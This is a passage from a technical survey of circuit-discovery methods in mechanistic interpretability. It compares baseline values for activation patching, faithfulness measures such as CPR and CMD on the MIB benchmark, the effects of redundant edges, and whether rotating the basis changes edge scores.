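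A constant is fitted because a replacement can insert false information about the input, which Li and Janson call spoofing, as well as delete true information. Suppose a node carries the information about which of four names comes next, and the model gives that name a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Without this information, the model's best prediction is 0.25 for each name, which has a KL divergence of 1.22 from the original prediction. If the node's activation comes from a random prompt instead, the model gives a wrong name a probability of 0.97 three times out of four, and this false information raises the average divergence to 3.29. A counterfactual that always indicates a wrong name raises it to 4.39.

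Replacing an edge's activation with a value that is independent of the input gives at least as high a loss as replacing it with the best constant. The expected loss from a random value is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. This applies to zero, the mean and resampled values, but not to counterfactual activations, which depend on the clean input. For example, the counterfactual version of a prompt usually keeps its template, so its activations may still supply useful information about the original sentence.

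Li and Janson compared the baseline values on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Their counterfactual prompts replaced the names with other random names. The table shows how much smaller the loss was under optimal ablation than under each alternative, and how closely each ranking matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Baseline value | Optimal loss as a share of this value's loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
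|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the typical loss under mean replacement and nearly nine tenths under zero replacement. Optimal and counterfactual values gave similar results for single components but differed more for circuits. The best 1,000-edge circuit under optimal ablation had a 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual values, 62% lower than under the mean and 88% lower than under resampling.

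The constants may account for part of this gain. Li and Janson trained them together with the edge masks, using uniform gradient sampling, so training could improve the fit by adjusting the constants as well as by choosing edges. A constant can encode what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name a particular prompt contains. Optimal ablation therefore gives $P$ an effect of 0, just as the mean does.

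Li and Janson also compare circuits that earlier researchers found by hand with the best circuits under each baseline value. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses only 29% lower than the hand-made ones on the indirect-object task and 42% lower on the year-comparison task. Under the other values, even smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85% and 70 to 84% lower, respectively. Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuits probably contain the important parts, so a test on which they score this poorly is mostly measuring spoofing. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on the hand-made circuits being nearly right.

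Li and Janson also compared a fitted constant with Gaussian noise, without relying on such circuits. They had GPT-2 XL complete facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" while the constant or noise hid the subject. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2%. Restoring layers around 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant thus separated the layers that matter for the last word from the rest more sharply than noise did.

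### Who decides what the circuit contains?

The best argument for counterfactual values is that they let a researcher choose what to vary, as with the prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre. Mueller and colleagues add that the model produces each counterfactual activation on some input, unlike a vector of zeros.

The combination of activations may still be unrealistic. After a patch, some nodes may carry information about the Colosseum and others about the Louvre, a conflict that may never have occurred in training. Using two prompts that share nearly all their words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

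A more serious objection is that the design of the pairs determines what the circuit will contain. Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactuals for "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and patching with each one identifies different parts of the model.

| Names in the counterfactual | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer and its position | Parts that track either one |
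| Mary and John … Mary | The answer, but not its position | Parts that track the name itself |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Parts that detect the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names | All parts that depend on the names |

Li and Janson regard the difficulty of designing prompt pairs as a reason to prefer fitted constants. Each new task needs new pairs, the two prompts usually have to match word for word in most positions, and there may be no suitable pair for a broad behaviour.

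Methods that avoid pairs still require a choice of baseline. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its workings are known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries position information from the input to an attention head. Positions are the same on every input, so a resampled value preserves this information and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Replacing the activation with zero destroys the information, so the circuit does need the edge.

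Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three circuit-finding methods, and none fully recovered the known circuit. That circuit contained the edges that matter when the baseline is zero, but the methods used or approximated resampled values. When Miller and colleagues applied all three methods to edges and compared the results with the circuit for resampled values, every method recovered it perfectly. They conclude that defining a correct circuit requires specifying the baseline value as well as the prompts. A researcher who uses zero on the indirect object task is looking for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while one who uses the mean takes that decision as given.

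How a pair is constructed may matter less than what it is meant to isolate. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how protein language models recognise repeated segments and, for one model, ESM-3, compared four ways of making the counterfactual sequence. One design substitutes amino acids using a standard similarity table, and another masks them. The choice affected the size of the circuits more than their mechanism, and circuits from the substitution design were largely contained in the others. But all four designs were meant to isolate repeat recognition, so the comparison gives little evidence about pairs that isolate different things, like those in the table above.

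Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several sets of counterfactuals. They suggest narrow changes for working out what each part of the model does, and broad changes for testing a finished circuit.

Zero is convenient because it requires neither pairs nor a reference set. The usual objection is that zero is not a special value for the model, and zeroing a node that normally outputs a large constant may severely disrupt the model. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero because it tests whether benchmark performance depends on a group of heads at all. In preliminary tests, replacing activations with mean values barely distinguished one group from another. The study treats a large drop under zero only as evidence that the model needs those heads, not as an estimate of what they do for a particular task.

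### How much do results change?

Miller and colleagues tested the same hand-made circuit for indirect object identification in different ways. The original test used mean values to replace the activations of all nodes outside the circuit, and of circuit nodes at positions where they were not supposed to act. In that test, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit scored lower with resampled values than with means. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced whole nodes, but not when they replaced edges.

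Other details of the test also changed the result. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well over 100%. Replacing activations at every position lowered it. Computing the mean over more prompts steadily raised the score, and the original test had used only about seven prompts per template. The same circuit can therefore pass or fail a fixed requirement, such as 85% faithfulness, depending on the test.

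The baseline value can also change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one kind of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores. Replacing the language neurons' activations with counterfactual values lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and 0.4 points on other tasks. With mean values, the drops were 6.2 and 0.6 points. The neurons look specialised either way, but the ratio between the two drops falls from 49 to about 10. The study attributes the larger drop on language tasks to the counterfactual values pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

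In 2026, Li and Subramani found similarly good agreement between zero and the mean. They first used zero to compare the damage from disabling a task's own circuit with the damage from disabling other tasks' circuits, then repeated the test with means over counterfactual inputs. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two values correlated at 0.97 across pairs of tasks. The extra damage from disabling a task's own circuit was 0.7 percentage points with zero and 1.6 with the mean for circuits found by EAP-IG, and 5.4 and 6.9 for circuits found by relevance patching.

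Agreement was weaker for circuits of single neurons, with correlations of 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for relevance patching. But disabling these circuits still hurt their own task much more than other tasks. For EAP-IG, the gap was 29.4 points with zero and 36.1 with the mean. The check supports the finding that neuron circuits are specific and circuits of larger components are not. It can't test how consistently the same components recur across prompts, because Li and Subramani changed only the value they used to disable finished circuits and kept the scores that had selected the components.

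In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changing the baseline value changed a conclusion. With resampled values, edges that appeared only in circuits for words of one frequency helped slightly more on those words than on others. This advantage was significant in all five Pythia models with resampled values but in none with mean values, and the paper attributes it to the resampled activations rather than to specialised edges. The advantage also disappeared with zero values, but this is weaker evidence because setting the excluded edges to zero cut accuracy to at most 0.5% in the models with 410 million parameters or more, leaving almost no room for a difference to appear. With mean values, the circuits' accuracy was between 14% and 68%.

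Sometimes the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined models that see sums with answers one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and continue the pattern. The model gave the ordinary answer every time, whether the activations of a group of heads were replaced with zero, a mean from ordinary addition, or the activations from a paired ordinary sum. This would be expected if these heads contribute very little to ordinary addition, since the three baseline values would then be nearly equivalent.

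For redundant parts of a network, whether they are replaced together matters much more than which baseline value replaces them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small by ranking heads on the effect of replacing each one alone. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a real backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. AUC was 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with Gaussian draws and 0.753 with the mean. The study's own method, which scores heads while others are also disabled, reached between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four values.

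### When discovery and testing use different values

A comparison between baseline values can depend on the baseline value used in the final test. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three kinds of baseline value in their benchmark and measured the circuits' distance from the full model, defined as the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes. They also trained a model to identify indirect objects using a known circuit. For this model, they measured AUROC, the probability that an edge inside the circuit scores higher than an edge outside it.

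| Value in EAP | GPT-2 small, indirect object (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object (distance) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (distance) | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

On GPT-2 small, the counterfactual ranking looks far better than the other two. It also had a lower distance than the mean ranking in all 11 combinations of model and task. But the counterfactual ranking had an advantage, because Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual values for the excluded edges in every test, the same kind of replacement that this ranking predicts. They say this result is to be expected.

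Because the circuit is known, the rankings can be compared without patching, using AUROC to score them against a list of correct edges. The counterfactual ranking had the lowest AUROC. A gap of 0.05 on a single model is too small to show that means are better, and the list of correct edges can itself depend on a baseline value, as in the compiled transformer. But the result weakens the case for taking the large difference on GPT-2 small as proof that counterfactual scores are more accurate in general.

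The row for optimal values also comes from a simplified version of the method. Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants separately from the circuit to save computation, then used them in EAP. Li and Janson fit the constants and the circuit together, because the best constants depend on which edges are missing. They consider EAP and ACDC incompatible with full optimal ablation, because it would require fitting new constants for every candidate circuit.

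### Guarantees over a range of values

A circuit may also work with one baseline value and fail with another that is only slightly different. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a patching-robust circuit as one that stays close to the full model for a whole continuous range of values:

$$\| f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f(x) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$$

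Here $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ is the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit takes the values $\alpha$. $\mathcal{Z}$ is a continuous region of inputs, and $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains every set of values that inputs from that region can produce outside the circuit. The researcher chooses the tolerance $\delta$.

Testing many samples can't establish this, because an untested input may still fail. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network. The circuit runs on $x$, while the full network runs on any input from the region and supplies the activations for components outside the circuit. They use a verification program to try to prove that no input in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. Their search removes one component at a time, as ACDC does with edges, and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

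On four small image-recognition tasks, only 38 to 58% of the circuits found with zero baselines met this standard, as did 33 to 63% of those found with mean baselines. The certified circuits all met it and were about the same size, but finding them took between 3 and 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the others.

With an ordinary faithfulness test, adding a component can make a circuit worse, for example if the component works against the right answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the method's guarantee also covers small changes to the circuit's own input, the range of replacement values is wide enough, and any combination of values from that range is possible. Under these conditions, the one-at-a-time search ends with a circuit that would lose its guarantee if any further group of components were removed.

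Current verification programs can't handle large language models, and the experiments used neurons and image filters, not edges. The researcher still has to choose the region of activations that the guarantee covers. A guarantee for activations near those on one set of images doesn't cover a vector of zeros outside that range, or a counterfactual used to answer a different question.

### Choosing a value

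The baseline value should depend on the research question, so a paper needs to state that question before reporting scores. A counterfactual activation suits a question about the difference between two inputs, such as how the model distinguishes "keys" from "key". A mean suits a question about what an edge adds beyond its usual contribution, and a resampled value can serve the same purpose if the researcher averages over enough draws. A fitted constant is the closest match for asking how well the model could perform without an edge, if there is enough computing time to fit it. Zero is appropriate when the edge's constant contribution is part of the question.

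The choice of baseline value for the final test also needs care. Testing with the same value used in discovery shows whether the search found a good circuit for the chosen question, while testing with a different value shows whether the circuit also works under another kind of replacement. A fair comparison of two baseline values needs both tests for each circuit. Otherwise, the choice of test may determine which value looks better, as it may have done on GPT-2 small.

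Researchers should also report results for at least two baseline values. If an edge scores high with zero and near zero with the mean, as $P$ does, it probably contributes about the same amount on every prompt in the task. If it scores high with a counterfactual but low with a fitted constant, much of its effect may come from the counterfactual activation misleading the model. An edge that ranks high under several baselines is a safer candidate for the circuit, although a redundant edge can still rank low under all of them.

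## How can one tell which ranking is better?

Different methods rank the edges differently whichever baseline value a researcher chooses, and nobody has a list of the correct edges for an ordinary language model. To judge a ranking, researchers therefore compare it with a circuit that people found by hand, check whether it recovers a circuit that someone deliberately built into a model, or measure how faithful its circuits are at many sizes.

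### Hand-found circuits

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand: identifying indirect objects, comparing years and completing Python documentation. They scored each method by its AUROC, which is 1 if every edge in the hand-found circuit ranks above every other edge and averages 0.5 for random rankings. EAP had the highest AUROC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third.

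A high score shows that a method agrees with the circuit earlier researchers found, which is useful evidence if that circuit is right. Syed and colleagues point out that hand-found circuits are imperfect and that this test works only on tasks people already understand. A method can also do well on the test without scoring edges accurately, as EAP did on the documentation task. And a circuit can overlap heavily with the hand-found one yet lack a crucial edge, such as the one from the embedding to MLP 0.

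### Circuits built into a model

Mueller and colleagues avoided imperfect reference circuits by using their known-circuit model, a transformer with six layers of four heads. On this model, EAP-IG over activations had an AUROC of 0.81, uniform gradient sampling 0.74, EAP 0.73, and EAP-IG over inputs and information flow routes 0.71 each. Exact patching scored only 0.28, so it tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others.

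Three random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths on this one model mean little, though 0.28 is harder to attribute to chance.

Because the list of edges is complete, this test can detect both the edges a ranking misses and those it wrongly includes. Mueller and colleagues know of no practical way to measure that in an ordinary model. But a small model trained to follow a chosen design may have fewer backup routes than a language model, so the method that does best on this test may not be the best on GPT-2.

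### Faithfulness at many sizes

Faithfulness needs no reference circuit, and Mueller and colleagues made it the main standard in their benchmark, MIB. The benchmark has four tasks:

- indirect object identification (40,000 examples)
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits (about 75,000)
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt (260)
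- school science questions from a dataset called ARC, in an easy and a hard set (about 7,500 in total)

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which leaves little behaviour to explain. The published comparison covers 11 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task. In the counterfactuals for the indirect-object task, a third name replaces the repeated one, so "John gave" might become "Bob gave". A private test set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

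For each ranking, Mueller and colleagues build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and measure the faithfulness $f$ of each one. They then summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

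The invented example below uses only four sizes.

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method R | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, method S | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.32 | 0.42 |

For method R, CPR is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.90, where each product is the width of an interval times the average faithfulness across it. Method S has a higher CPR because its circuits outperform the full model. CMD penalises this overshoot, so it ranks R above S. If a curve never rises above 1, CMD is 1 minus CPR, so the two measures carry the same information.

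Mueller and colleagues also rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so a method's results on the two measures come from different sets of circuits.

Random rankings provide a floor, with a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 small. A circuit would get these scores if it recovered nothing with up to half of the edges, then improved linearly to full recovery with all of them, because the area under that curve is 0.25. A CPR near 0.25 is therefore a failure, even though it might look like partial success.

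By the same arithmetic, both measures have a weakness in that they give small circuits little weight. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges account for only about 2% of either measure, while those with 50% to 100% account for half. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging faithfulness over a logarithmic scale of sizes instead, and counting any value above 1 as 1. It compares two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then rises above 1. The second is better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scores higher on the logarithmic average (0.76 against 0.59).

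A larger area under the curve also doesn't guarantee that a smaller circuit will reach a given target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compared an ordinary GPT-2 small with one trained to resist adversarial attacks. The ordinary model had the larger area, 0.87 to 0.60, but needed 16,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness on the indirect object task, while the other model needed 2,000.

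### Comparing edges with nodes

MIB also compares circuits made of edges with circuits made of nodes or parts of nodes, which requires a common unit of size. Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

$N_u$ is the set of coordinates in the output of node $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates that the circuit keeps. A node that the circuit keeps whole counts as all of its outgoing edges. If the circuit keeps 192 of a node's 768 coordinates, each of those edges counts as a quarter of an edge.

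On this measure, including a whole node adds many edges to a circuit. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, while the smallest circuit size allows only 32. Mueller and colleagues therefore score individual coordinates in their node-based tests.

### Results by method

The table shows results on the public test set, all using counterfactual values. The last two columns are the published scores averaged over all 11 combinations.

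| Method | GPT-2, indirect object (CMD) | Qwen, indirect object (CMD) | Qwen, multiple choice (CMD) | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
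| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Node version with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

EAP-IG over inputs has the best average on both measures, but its lead over EAP on CMD is tiny. Its larger lead on CPR comes partly from overshoot, including a score of 3.20 for Gemma-2 on indirect objects. Edge circuits beat node circuits by a wide margin on CMD, but there are exceptions on CPR, where the node version with integrated gradients has the highest multiple-choice scores for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

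EAP's results for Qwen on indirect objects show how much the selection rule matters. Its CMD of 0.15 with absolute scores is far better than random, but its CPR of 0.26 with signed scores is not. One possible reason is that EAP gives negative scores to some edges that the model needs.

Exact patching shows the opposite pattern on the same model and task. It scores much better than EAP on CPR (1.21 vs. 0.26) but much worse on CMD (0.49 vs. 0.15), where lower is better. Its CMD on the private test set is almost the same, 0.48, so an unlucky choice of test prompts doesn't explain the poor score.

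### Why exact scores can lose

Exact patching replaces one edge at a time, while a faithfulness test replaces thousands at once, so the two can give different results when edges are redundant.

Suppose a network has the redundant pair $\min(a + b, 1)$ from the comparison of scoring methods and three weaker edges. All five edges have an activation of 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and the output metric is

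$$M = \min(a + b,\,1) + 0.4c + 0.05d + 0.05e$$

Edges $a$ and $b$ form an OR gate, because either one alone is enough. As before, their exact scores are 0, and EAP-IG over inputs gives them 0.5 each. The two methods give the other three edges the same scores. Replacing both $a$ and $b$ lowers $M$ by 1, which is more than the other three edges contribute in total. The table shows the faithfulness of the circuits that the two rankings produce, and of the best circuit of each size.

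| Edges kept | Exact ranking | EAP-IG ranking | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 ($c$) | 0.67 ($a$) | 0.67 ($a$) |
| 2 | 0.30 ($c, d$) | 0.67 ($a, b$) | 0.93 ($a, c$) |
| 3 | 0.33 ($c, d, e$) | 0.93 ($a, b, c$) | 0.97 ($a, c, d$) |
| 4 | 1.00 ($c, d, e, a$) | 0.97 ($a, b, c, d$) | 1.00 ($a, c, d, e$) |

The exact ranking adds minor edges to the circuit before it reaches the OR gate. EAP-IG does better at small sizes but uses a place on the redundant second member of the pair. No fixed score for $b$ can solve this, because $b$ adds nothing when $a$ is in the circuit but is essential when $a$ is absent.

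The name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups are arranged similarly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the primary name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. They then repeated the measurement while holding samples of later heads at their clean values, so that those heads could not compensate. The effect of the primary heads rose to 1.16, and the effect of the backups fell to 0.60.

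Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner around this idea. It patches sets of heads at once, raises the probability of drawing the heads in the most damaging sets, and gradually shrinks the sets. They tested it on 15 combinations of model and task. With one configuration per model, its average faithfulness score was 0.59, the same as for exact patching of single heads ranked by signed effect. It reached 0.61 with settings chosen separately for each task, but they chose those settings using the same score they report.

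Redundancy therefore clearly distorts some scores, but accounting for it did little for average faithfulness in that study. Exact patching's score fell from 0.59 to 0.50 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by absolute effect, a larger change than any gain from scoring heads together. Their experiments used heads, so the relative size of these effects could differ for edges. Mueller and colleagues also gave exact patching fewer examples because it takes long to run, and their results don't show how much this or redundancy contributed to the 0.49 on Qwen. They note that uniform gradient sampling takes many edges into account at once and still doesn't score highest.

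### Ensembles and later results

If methods make different errors, combining their scores might cancel some of them. *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a shared task built on MIB. One of its entries averaged the scores of EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG, another started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, and a hybrid averaged all four sets of scores. These are the results on the private test set.

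| Method | GPT-2, indirect object (CPR) | Qwen, indirect object (CPR) | Qwen, multiple choice (CPR) | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

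Plain averaging did not improve results overall. The hybrid improved CPR by 0.24 without improving CMD, so its circuits outperform the full model by a wider margin but don't match the full model's behaviour any more closely. Mondorf and colleagues tuned the pruning step separately for each combination, which EAP-IG did not need. They also couldn't exactly reproduce the published reference scores on the public test set.

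Differences in set-up can change scores by more than such gains. For EAP-IG on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 1.85 on the public test set, while Nikankin and colleagues report 2.49. Part of the gap may arise because Nikankin and colleagues selected edges with greedy search, while Mueller and colleagues mostly took the top *n* edges.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried dropping edges whose sign was uncertain across resampled data. On the validation set this raised CPR in all six combinations they tested, but for Qwen on indirect objects it worsened CMD from 0.03 to 0.28. The filter may well have removed edges that the full model relies on.

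Papers on newer methods use the same two measures. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four model families. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a trained ranking and reports its CPR on a test set called MIB+. Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated that method's published circuits on 12 combinations in MIB and found that its higher CPR came mostly from overshoot. Its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Both methods ranked nodes, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the edge results above.

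### Can very different circuits be equally faithful?

Even a very faithful circuit may be one of many. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small to find a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then trained another mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found this way, which had an average accuracy of 99.6%.

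Chen and colleagues used a lenient criterion, though. They counted an answer as right if the correct name was more probable than the other name, so a circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 could score as well as one that matched the model's usual 3.8. They also set excluded edges to zero, while MIB uses counterfactual values.

A stricter criterion made the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times with different random starts. The lowest Jaccard index between any two circuits was 0.06 when they were trained only to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they were trained to match the model's full output distribution. An index of 0.34 is well above chance for circuits of about 500 edges, but the circuits can still differ in many of their edges.

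Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge path that reaches 86.7% accuracy by itself. It runs from the embedding to MLP 0, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Here too, the effects of removing edges one at a time don't predict the effect of removing them together. The result is puzzling, and a simple OR gate can't explain it, because the edges lie on one path and removing any one of them should already block it.

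High faithfulness shows that a ranking's top edges are sufficient under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show that the model relies on them more than on other edges. A researcher can test reliance more directly by patching the circuit and letting the rest of the model respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this, and subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, patching EAP-IG's top heads damaged the target task as much as patching those of the strongest methods on four of five tasks, but on three tasks it damaged the other tasks even more.

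### A fair comparison

A comparison between two rankings is informative only if little else differs between them. The results above suggest the following protocol:

1. Score both methods on the same prompt pairs, with the same number of pairs and the same output metric. Keep separate prompts for tuning and for the final test.
2. Use the same baseline value for both methods when scoring edges, and again when testing circuits.
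3. Apply the same selection rule to both. Because signed and absolute scores can reverse a result, try each rule with each method.
4. Compare circuits of equal size on the same graph, and use the weighted edge count if one method scores nodes. Publish the whole faithfulness curve, since CPR and CMD say little about circuits with 1% of the edges.
5. Include random rankings that go through the same selection step, and rerun the reference methods instead of copying published scores.
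6. Give each method a similar amount of tuning, and report how much it had.
7. Repeat the comparison on at least 20 resampled sets of prompts. Run both methods on each set and report the spread of the difference between them.

Suppose one method's average CPR is 0.1 higher than another's, but it scores higher on only 12 of 20 samples. Two equally good methods would split the samples at least that unevenly about half the time, so the researcher has no good reason yet to prefer either ranking.

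## Can a rotation change an edge's score?

All the rankings compared so far score whole edges and describe each activation in the standard basis. Rotating that basis would not change the rankings from EAP, EAP-IG or exact patching, because every edge's total score stays the same. This holds even if the model stores a feature such as the subject's grammatical number along a diagonal direction. A rotation does change how the total divides among the coordinates, which matters to anyone who scores or patches only part of a vector.

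### Why the total stays the same

An EAP score is a dot product. As before, $d$ is the difference between the clean and the counterfactual activation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the metric at the receiving node's input. A rotation turns an activation $a$ into $Qa$, where $Q$ is a square matrix with $Q^{\top}Q = I$, so the difference becomes $Qd$. The gradient becomes $Qg$, because a small step has to change the metric by the same amount whichever coordinates describe it. The new score is

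$$(Qd)^{\top}(Qg) = d^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,g = d^{\top}g$$

For example, $d = (3, 4)$ and $g = (2, 1)$ give a score of 6 + 4 = 10. The earlier rotation, which turned (3, 4) into (5, 0), turns the gradient $g$ into (2, −1), so the score is 10 + 0 = 10.

EAP-IG multiplies the same difference by an average of several gradients. Each gradient rotates with the axes, so their average does too, and the product stays the same. Conductance sums one such product per step, and a rotation changes none of them. Exact patching swaps one whole vector for another without using a gradient, and the model's output doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe those vectors.

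Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues set out the same algebra for image classifiers in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations and immediately rotates them back, so the network computes the same function. They prove that the scores of the rotated parts add up to the original total, both for gradient products and for layer-wise relevance propagation. This suggests that the total is also preserved in relevance patching, since its scores are products of the same kind.

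The resulting circuits don't change either. Hanna and colleagues take the absolute value of an edge's score only after adding up the contributions from each coordinate, so their greedy search picks the same edges in every basis. A rotation also leaves the errors of the gradient methods unchanged, because it changes neither the EAP score nor the exact score, and a saturated edge stays saturated.

Some whole-edge scores do depend on the axes. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method measures distance by summing the absolute values of coordinates, and a rotation can change that sum. In the earlier example, the vectors (3, 2) and (1, −1) added to (4, 1), and the first got all the importance. After a 45-degree rotation, the same calculation gives the first vector 0.75 of the importance and the second 0.25.

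The baseline value can cause a similar problem. Gaussian noise that ignores the correlations between coordinates has a different distribution after a rotation, so it can change an edge's exact score. Zero, mean and counterfactual baselines avoid this because they are the same vectors in any coordinates.

### What depends on the coordinates

Suppose an edge has a difference of (1, 1, 1, 1) and a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1). Each coordinate contributes 1 to a total of 4. If we rotate the axes until the first one points along (1, 1, 1, 1), both vectors become (2, 0, 0, 0), and the first coordinate contributes all 4. A researcher who keeps only coordinates that score at least 2 would discard the whole edge in the standard basis but keep its whole effect in the rotated one.

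Now suppose the difference is (4, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs change only the first coordinate, while the metric responds only to the second, so both terms are 0. A 45-degree rotation gives new axes along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The difference has a coordinate of $4/\sqrt{2}$ on each new axis, and the gradient has coordinates of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The two terms are now +2 and −2, so the total is still 0.

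These terms predict the effect of patching one part of the vector. Suppose the clean activation is (4, 3) and the counterfactual one is (0, 3). Patching only the part along (1, 1) gives (2, 1). The metric falls by 2 because the second coordinate falls from 3 to 1, a value it has on neither input. Patching only the part along (1, −1) gives (2, 5) and raises the metric by 2. Patching both parts gives (0, 3) and leaves the metric unchanged.

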